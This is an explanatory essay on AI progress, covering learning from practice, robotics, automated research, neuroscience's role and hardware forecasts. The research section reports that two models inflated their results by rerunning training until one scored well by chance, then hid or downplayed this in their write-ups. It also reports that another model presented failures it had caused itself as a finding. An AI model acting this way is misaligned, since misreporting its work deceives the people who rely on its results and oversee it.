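People keep learning all their lives, but a language model's weights usually stay fixed once customers are using it. The model has to carry new lessons forward as text, in notes or in a record of the conversation. The benchmark in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures how well that works. A model plays the opening part of an obscure, card-based board game ten times, with 21 objectives to find and complete. Only the last two games count, so it can use the first eight to experiment.

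Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found no sign that the models learned, even over 30 games. They completed far fewer objectives than an experienced person, who had completed 20. Their main problem was "fatigue", which removes cards from a player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty, so a player who avoids fatigue has more time to pursue objectives.

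| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |

The models also tried few starting decks, although the best deck might yield twice as many objectives as the worst. A written strategy guide helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so poor notes were not their only difficulty. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

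Within months, starting with GPT-6 Astra, leading models were scoring above the median person on average and occasionally matching the best. Higher scores could mean only that a model plays better from the start, so Epoch AI also compares each model's score after ten games with its score when it gets only two. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports the largest improvements from Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2.

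The comparison with people is based on 13 players and may overstate how much they learned. They knew their first games would not count, so they had less reason to try for a high score in them, though Epoch AI saw no one treat those games as unimportant.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* found similarly fast progress on long practical tasks in which an agent receives feedback as it works. Across successive generations of models, agents' learning speed doubled about every three months, or about 16-fold a year. ByteDance designed the test and also develops its own models, so an outside replication would be useful.

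Epoch AI found that practising for 18 games instead of ten contributed little to the gains on the board game, whereas newer models took better notes. Notes may still be a poor way to store a skill. A machine that changed its weights as it worked could practise more as people do, but customers could no longer share one set of weights. More memory and bandwidth would make separate sets more practical. Developers would also need a method that lets a network learn for years without losing what it already knows. Brains do this reasonably well, so neuroscientists might be able to supply such a method.

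### Physical skill

Moravec noticed in the 1980s that it was easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He thought this was because evolution had been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning for very little time.

In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that its π*0.6 model could enable robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Letting the robots learn from their own attempts more than doubled their throughput on some of the hardest tasks. The company had chosen these tasks and trained the robots for them, so the result does not show how well they would handle an unfamiliar task in a new kitchen.

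Data for training robots is scarce. The internet holds trillions of words but few records of how hard a hand should grip a wet glass, and a robot has to collect such records in real time. Faster chips allow more practice in simulation, but simulators are least accurate for contact between soft or slippery objects. Better ways to learn from practice therefore look more promising than hardware alone. Understanding the nervous system could also help, since circuits in the spinal cord handle much of an animal's movement without first needing a signal from the brain. The virtual fly made by Eon Systems needed ready-made controllers for its legs because the model lacked the equivalent circuits. But robots have learned to walk over rough ground by trial and error, with no model of a spinal cord.

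### Open-ended research and professional work

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Owen and Bye tested whether models could make a discovery comparable to a recent human one. They gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and asked them to invent a way to improve a language model after its main training. For comparison they used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a published technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the SDPO paper.

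On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and at equal training times it achieved 15% of the gain. The method also seemed to come largely from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their reported results by repeating almost identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and their transcripts show that they recognised this effect. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's final write-up did not mention its reruns.

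Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. They still did not match its results, so models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one. In an earlier Princeton project called CRUX, described in *Evaluations and Measurement*, researchers gave AI agents questions from their own unpublished papers and rejected what the agents produced.

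Similar weaknesses show up in ordinary professional work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly and graded them by the standards for employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general ability, and none of them met the standard for employees either.

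Progress is quick, however. The Remote Labor Index is a set of complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate on it rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its own test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

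AI can also speed up research without being able to do all of it. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from this that AI could be improving itself without people within a year. METR's estimate is compatible with Owen and Bye's results, because researchers can hand over most of the coding and experiments while still choosing the questions and checking the answers.

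The two models in Owen and Bye's test would probably have failed even with more computing time, since they used some of what they had on reruns that taught them nothing. They needed better judgement about which ideas to pursue and whether a result was real. Training can probably improve that judgement, but it takes months to recognise good research, so the feedback is slow and expensive. A theory of the brain would probably add little here unless it explained how scientists develop such judgement from so few projects.

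### What neuroscience has given AI

Neuroscience helped at the beginning. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that fires when its inputs reach a threshold, and showed that networks of such neurons could carry out logical operations. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a network of similar units that could learn by adjusting its weights.

Convolutional networks, which made computers good at recognising images, were based partly on the brain's visual cortex. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in one small part of the view, and others that keep responding when the edge shifts. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a 1980 network, and by 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a similar network to read handwritten digits. These networks also use the same weights at every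 position in the image, which the brain cannot do.

Reinforcement learning grew partly out of psychologists' experiments on how animals learn from rewards. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned the idea into algorithms in the 1980s. One of them learns from the difference between the predicted reward and the actual reward. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the firing of certain dopamine neurons resembles that difference, so in this case AI helped explain the brain.

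The case that brain science contributed little to AI rests mostly on later developments. In 2017, Google researchers working on translation introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They wanted a network that chips could train quickly by processing all the words of a passage at once. The transformer's central operation, called attention, weights and combines lists of numbers, and its inventors did not derive it from the psychology of attention. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether brains do anything like backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how a small change in each of a network's weights would affect its error. Sutton himself argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in people's ideas about how thinking works.

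Both accounts can be right. The ideas AI took from neuroscience are broad and decades old, and none required a theory of the whole brain. A partial finding can therefore be very useful to engineers, but it does not follow that AI now depends on further findings.

### The NeuroAI proposal and its critics

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022; journal version 2023), Zador and more than 20 colleagues, including Lillicrap, Kording and LeCun, called neuroscience "an essential driver" of AI and argued for more investment in research that joins the two fields. They also proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to handle the physical world as well as a living one does. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam. They reasoned that such skills evolved over more than 500 million years, and that performance at language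 and games, where AI was already strong, is a poor measure of them.

Around the same time, the software research company Galois went further in *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, suggesting that a gap in neuroscience might be "the ultimate limiting factor" for human-like AI. Neuroscientists know a lot about single neurons and large brain regions, but have few theories of how the circuits in between produce thought. Galois listed language, complex reasoning and explicit memory among the abilities affected. Language models have since improved enormously at language and complex reasoning without such theories, so the claim looks wrong for those two. Galois did allow for this possibility, noting that the engineers who replaced horses with cars did not need to study horses closely.

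The NeuroAI proposal has held up better because it focused on movement and perception. *Bio-inspired AI* (2024) supports the embodied test, partly because people tend to redefine intelligence whenever a machine passes an older test. But a test of physical skill does not specify how to build a machine that passes it. If a robot trained by trial and error built the dam, the proposal would be wrong about the need for neuroscience, even though its goal was good.

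In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) ask that a model be skilled and also that its internal activity match a brain's as closely as one individual's brain matches another's. This is a sensible standard for scientists who want to know how brains work, since many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. It is much less relevant to someone who only wants a capable machine, and Feather and colleagues say that the brain is not necessarily the upper limit of intelligence.

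## Which constraint binds: the argument premise by premise

Some people think hardware would hold builders back even after neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. Their argument has four premises:

1. A theory of the brain would tell builders what to compute.
2. Computing it takes a certain amount of hardware, R.
3. Nobody will have R before a certain date.
4. No cheaper method does the same tasks.

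If all four premises are true, no machine can match people before that date. The argument gives only an earliest date, because a machine could still fail for another reason once the hardware is available.

An opposing argument starts from the claim that existing hardware is already good enough, and concludes that missing ideas are the limit.

### Turning a theory into a program

Byrnes makes the best case for the first premise, although he rejects the argument's conclusion. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that programmers could turn a correct and complete theory of the cortex into a simulation that does everything the real cortex does, including seeing, reasoning and running a company. Researchers have published dozens of theories about what the cortex's six or so layers do, but the theories disagree and have led only to toy simulations. Byrnes therefore concludes that nobody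 knows how the cortex works.

The main objection is that a theory would supply the brain's learning rule but not what any adult brain has learned, so the program would still have to go through something like a childhood. R must therefore include the resources needed for training, but the objection does not refute the premise.

### How much hardware, and by when

R is several quantities, and estimates of each vary enormously. Counting the work of the brain's cells gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and estimates of storage run from under a gigabyte to hundreds of terabytes. The best reason to expect a large R is that everyday knowledge doesn't compress well. The strongest objection is that the high estimates are based on how the brain works, and a different design might need far less.

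This uncertainty affects the date less when computing power is growing quickly. If a project's computing power triples every year, a ten-thousand-fold range in R puts only 8.4 years between the earliest and latest dates. If computing power stops growing, the same range could be the difference between a machine that people can already build and one they can never build.

Existing hardware can meet much of the plausible range of requirements for running a single machine. One AI chip exceeds 10¹⁵ operations a second, and about 200 chips can hold 59 terabytes of synaptic strengths. The third premise is more plausible for training, and for an emulation that models every branch of every neuron.

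Even for training, the date depends on more than hardware. The smallest of Cotra's totals for training a brain-sized network is 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 methods, 20,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4 in 2025. If the largest training runs grow threefold a year from there, they would reach that total in about nine years, around 2034.

| Improvement in training methods | When a run could be large enough |
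|---|---|
| None after 2020 | 2034 |
| Threefold a year until 2025, then none | 2029 |
| Threefold a year throughout | 2027 |

Hardware grows threefold a year in every row, yet the dates differ by seven years. The recent trend is faster. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites growth of 4.5-fold a year and guesses that it will be 3.5-fold in future, partly because developers probably won't keep making training runs longer. None of these dates is a forecast of human-level AI, since nobody knows whether such a run would produce it.

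### Whether a cheaper method exists

Proving the fourth premise would require ruling out every method nobody has thought of yet, but the premise has some support. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes writes that when people propose a better design for intelligence, he usually thinks the brain already uses it or has something better. He guesses that leaving out functions such as smell would save a factor of about two.

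He expects a much larger saving, perhaps a hundredfold, from programming the brain's methods directly instead of simulating its neurons, but he doesn't justify the number. His example is the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990. In 2011 a programmer struggled to get a perfect imitation of it to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, while less exact ones had run the games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

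Some tasks also need very little hardware. Christiano pointed out in 2018 that a program with a "brain" far smaller than an insect's can play chess much better than people. Byrnes checked this and thought a network with fewer than 50 million weights could do it, whereas a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano expected science to make better use of a human brain than chess does, but said it was unclear how much better.

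The first and fourth premises are therefore in tension, because builders with a theory good enough to work out what to compute could probably also work out what to leave out. The exception is an emulation of a particular brain, where a method that needed fewer computing resources but worked differently would not count as success.

### Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts

Moravec put numbers on the hardware argument in 1998. Scaling up from the retina, he concluded that matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second (100 million MIPS) and, at one byte per synapse, 100 terabytes of memory. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, and expected home computers to be fast enough before 2030.

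Moravec was about right on speed. The RTX 4090 graphics card, released in 2022, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and had a launch price of $1,599, less than $1,000 in 1998 money. It reaches that speed only on suitable work, but Moravec's deadline was 2030. He was wrong to believe that computers would continue to have roughly one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, as they had throughout their history. The card has 24 gigabytes, about 1/4,000 of his figure for the brain.

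Moravec also misjudged what people would pay. He doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to produce one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. AI companies now spend billions because they can copy a trained model and sell it to many customers at once. He had foreseen the copying and suggested that supercomputers would do the training for large numbers of robots.

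His prediction about the order of progress has held up well. He imagined human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks by about 2048. In 2026, AI systems can prove difficult theorems, but robots are still clumsy.

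The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected faster growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted how much computing speed $1,000 could buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The doubling time had fallen from three years to two and then to one. He thought transistors would stop shrinking by 2019, but that some other technology would take over. According to A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way's *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004), he projected from this trend that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one human brain in 2023 and of the whole human race in 2049.

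Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing by 2023. Nvidia's B300 performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second and costs about $43,000. At that price, $1,000 adjusted for inflation would buy about a hundredth of Kurzweil's figure. If computing per dollar kept improving at the recent rate of 49% a year, his milestone would arrive in the late 2030s. Whether a forecast fits the performance of today's chips can therefore depend on its estimate of the brain.

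AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes Kurzweil's 2005 book as calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient", with the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his dates as 2029 for an AI that can do everything a person can, and 2045 for the "Singularity", when people would merge with their machines. Computing power is still much more expensive than he predicted it would be by now, and nobody has reverse-engineered the brain. Yet 2029 no longer looks far-fetched, because developers have made up for this by spending much more than he assumed and by training on human text.

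### "The pacing factor for AI"

Moravec's paper also claimed that AI improves about as fast as the computers available to researchers. As evidence, he noted that AI programs had run at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while general computing power grew 100,000-fold. Chess programmers had access to much faster machines throughout, and their programs improved steadily until Deep Blue beat the world champion.

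The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, raised two objections. First, if researchers' computers set the pace of progress, firing most of the researchers and giving the rest supercomputers should speed it up. Second, Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they thought computing power limited progress there. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, where faster computers might not help.

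Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for supercomputers, and that cheaper substitutes had disappointed. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways to run a robot-mapping program on a machine with 4,096 processors. Communication delays limited the program to about 40 MIPS, only twice the speed of his desktop computer. He also blamed the computer scientist John McCarthy and others for teaching generations of students that AI did not need more power.

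When Hanson pressed him, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers. But he wrote that under the circumstances of 1998, "computer power is the pacing factor for AI." He then made a simple model in which 1,000 researchers have one computer each, the price of computing halves every year, and AI arrives when each researcher's share reaches 100 million MIPS.

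| Researchers | Computers each | Year AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Firing 99% of the researchers brings the date forward by only six years, and that assumes the remaining ten make all the discoveries in time. Moravec doubted that they could, because discoveries depend partly on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson answered that the model needed a rule for how quickly a given number of researchers and computers produce successful ideas. He pointed out that if a larger team had no disadvantages, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

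Later events favour Moravec on Hanson's second objection. Language models acquired a huge amount of knowledge from text, without anyone typing it in. This took a great deal of computation, so faster computers did help with problems that had seemed to depend on knowledge.

Sandberg objected in the same commentary that the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. He instead counted the links between groups of neurons in the cortex and got 10¹⁶ operations a second, 100 times Moravec's figure. If computing power doubled every year, as it was then doing, the higher figure would delay Moravec's date by less than seven years.

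### Birds and aircraft

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, used a historical comparison to argue that hardware sets the date. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), he imagines someone in the late 1800s who predicts that people will build flying machines soon after engines produce as much power per kilogram as bird muscle. A sceptic replies that nobody knows how buzzards soar without flapping, or how birds steer.

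The optimist would have been right. Kokotajlo worked out the argument first and then had an assistant collect figures for engines of the period. The engine of the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft produced close to the same power per kilogram as bird muscle, and engines in general were reaching that level at about the same time. Researchers still have no comprehensive theory of flapping flight. Kokotajlo concludes that engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, and that insight and experiment determined who invented it.

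He explains that extra power makes the design problem easier. With an engine 100 times stronger for its weight, even a crude machine with a rotor at each end could fly. He grants that some designs, such as Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, would have failed with any engine. Similarly, he expects more AI designs to work with larger networks and longer training.

Kokotajlo also thinks the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that a machine has to be complex. Even if a simple network ten times the brain's size would work just as well, evolution would still have produced a small, intricate brain, because one ten times larger would use ten times the energy and be very hard to give birth to. Someone who thinks AI lacks an essential property of the brain therefore has to show that machines need it, and that engineers won't find it soon after they can train large enough networks for long enough.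 Kokotajlo thought one could make such a case about learning from little data, but he wasn't yet convinced by it.

The history of flight shows that engineers can match a natural ability without fully understanding the animal, but it is weaker evidence about when they will do so. Kokotajlo himself calls this evidence weak, because it is a single case, and his assistant could not find figures for many engines. The Wright brothers also used theory. *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* points out that they studied birds, helped develop simple models of lift and tested their designs in wind tunnels.

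It is also much harder to say when computers have caught up with brains. Training runs passed Cotra's figure for a human lifetime, 10²⁴ FLOP, several years ago. But an open model with a trillion weights still has only one weight for every hundred synapses in the brain. Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" undefined, so it is unclear whether his prediction should have come true by now.

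Even for flight, the power required was not fixed. In 1979 a cyclist pedalled the Gossamer Albatross across the English Channel. For its weight, it needed only about a tenth of the power of the Wright brothers' engine, because of lighter materials and a better design. If designers had known how to build it in 1903, they would not have needed an engine.

### The argument that hardware is already sufficient

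The opposing argument also has premises that one can test:

1. With the right program, a certain amount of hardware could match a person.
2. Builders already have that much hardware.
3. No machine yet matches a person.

The missing program must therefore be the limit.

McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, held this view for decades. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that he thought the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. He added that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, so nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. Others said similar things about the computers of their own day. In the commentary on Moravec's paper, the engineer Dan Clemmensen guessed that reprogrammable chips already made the hardware affordable, which left "merely" a small matter of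 programming.

McCarthy's claim is doubtful for memory, even if not for speed. The Cray-1, the fastest computer of 1977, had 8 megabytes of main memory. Landauer's estimate of how much a person remembers, one of the lowest, is about 16 times larger. Disks could have held the rest, but reading from them would have slowed the program.

Byrnes makes the claim about modern hardware, where it is much more plausible. He expects someone to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He argues that the cortex shows such a core exists, because it repeats one basic design about 100 million times and the instructions for building it fit in the genome. Humans later used the same brain that evolved on the savannah to invent farming, science and rockets. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough even to train such an AI from scratch.

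He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation used for the leading language models of 2022, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten H100s at their full 8-bit speed would finish in 12 days, which agrees with his guess of a couple of weeks. He expects the idea to take 5 to 25 years to find. But once an early version does anything impressive, he thinks 30 person-years of work or less would take it far beyond human ability. By then, researchers who got stuck could draw on about 100,000 papers' worth of detail from neuroscience.

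The first premise depends on what counts as hardware. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that a brain moves 10²³ to 10²⁵ bytes in 30 years, about one for each operation it performs. AI chips perform 100 to 1,000 operations per byte they move, so GPT-4's training moved far less data than a brain does in that time. But by the same ratio, Grok 4's training moved 5 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁴ bytes, within the brain's range. The objection is therefore much weaker now for the largest companies, though not for someone with one graphics card.

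Another objection is that a simple idea may still work badly at first. A reply to Byrnes's post argues that the first version of a new method might need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain uses in a lifetime. At 3 × 10²³ FLOP per lifetime, that would be 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to what Grok 4's training run used. Only a few companies could afford it, and other developers would have to wait for cheaper hardware or a more efficient version. The reply adds that AlphaGo Zero's method probably needed 30 to 300 times more computation to play far above the best human than to match a skilled player.

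The argument's main weakness is its conclusion. Even if a sufficient program exists, more hardware might bring success sooner, in which case hardware is still a binding constraint. In an extreme example, Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually run a human-level AI on a home computer from 1995, but that it might take them a hundred or a thousand years to get close. If he is right, the hardware was sufficient in 1995, but faster machines could bring human-level AI centuries sooner.

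Cheap hardware can also help people find the missing idea. In the discussion under *Foom and Doom 1*, one reader calculated that a training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Researchers could then afford many experiments at the scale of a human lifetime, which nobody could when McCarthy was working.

Byrnes also answers the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable idea. He concedes that breakthroughs seldom arrive many years after they first became possible, but gives wheels on suitcases as an exception. He also cites the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework.

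### Trading methods against hardware

If hardware grows by a constant factor each year, a better method saves as many years as the hardware would have taken to provide the same gain:

years saved = log(gain from the method) / log(annual growth in hardware).

If hardware grows threefold a year, a method that cuts the computation tenfold lets a project start log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1, years earlier. A project that would otherwise have to wait until 2032 could start early in 2030.

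| Annual growth in computing power | Years saved by a tenfold better method |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold, if a budget is fixed and only prices fall | 5.7 |
| 2.6-fold, the recent growth in the world's stock of AI chips | 2.4 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 |
| 4.5-fold, the past trend for the largest training runs | 1.5 |

Better methods therefore help most when hardware improves slowly. If hardware stopped improving, a tenfold better method could make possible a project that would otherwise never be feasible. If hardware and methods each improved threefold a year, the combined gain would be ninefold a year, and an additional tenfold improvement in methods would save only about one year.

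Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a real example. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier, took 30.8 million hours on slightly better chips. This elevenfold saving is equivalent to 2.2 years of threefold annual growth. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's progress, because Meta had chosen a simple design that uses every weight for every token.

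Estimates of the usual rate of improvement vary. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, collects three estimates of about three- or fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that between 2023 and 2025 the computation needed to match an earlier model fell 16- to 60-fold a year, counting improvements made after pretraining. At those rates, it would fall tenfold every seven to ten months. But the higher figures are for matching abilities that some model already has, and a developer attempting something for the first time can't count on the same reduction.

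The formula also treats methods and hardware as independent, although many methods help only in large training runs. Researchers had estimated that methods for pretraining language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Their summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the improvement to methods that depend on scale. If hardware had stayed at its 2012 level, developers would have gained little from inventing these methods.

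A forecaster therefore cannot simply add a fixed rate of progress in methods to a separate forecast for chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the finding as weak evidence that past rates of progress are a poor guide to future ones. A shortage of chips would slow AI both by leaving developers with less computing power and by reducing the benefit they get from their best ideas.
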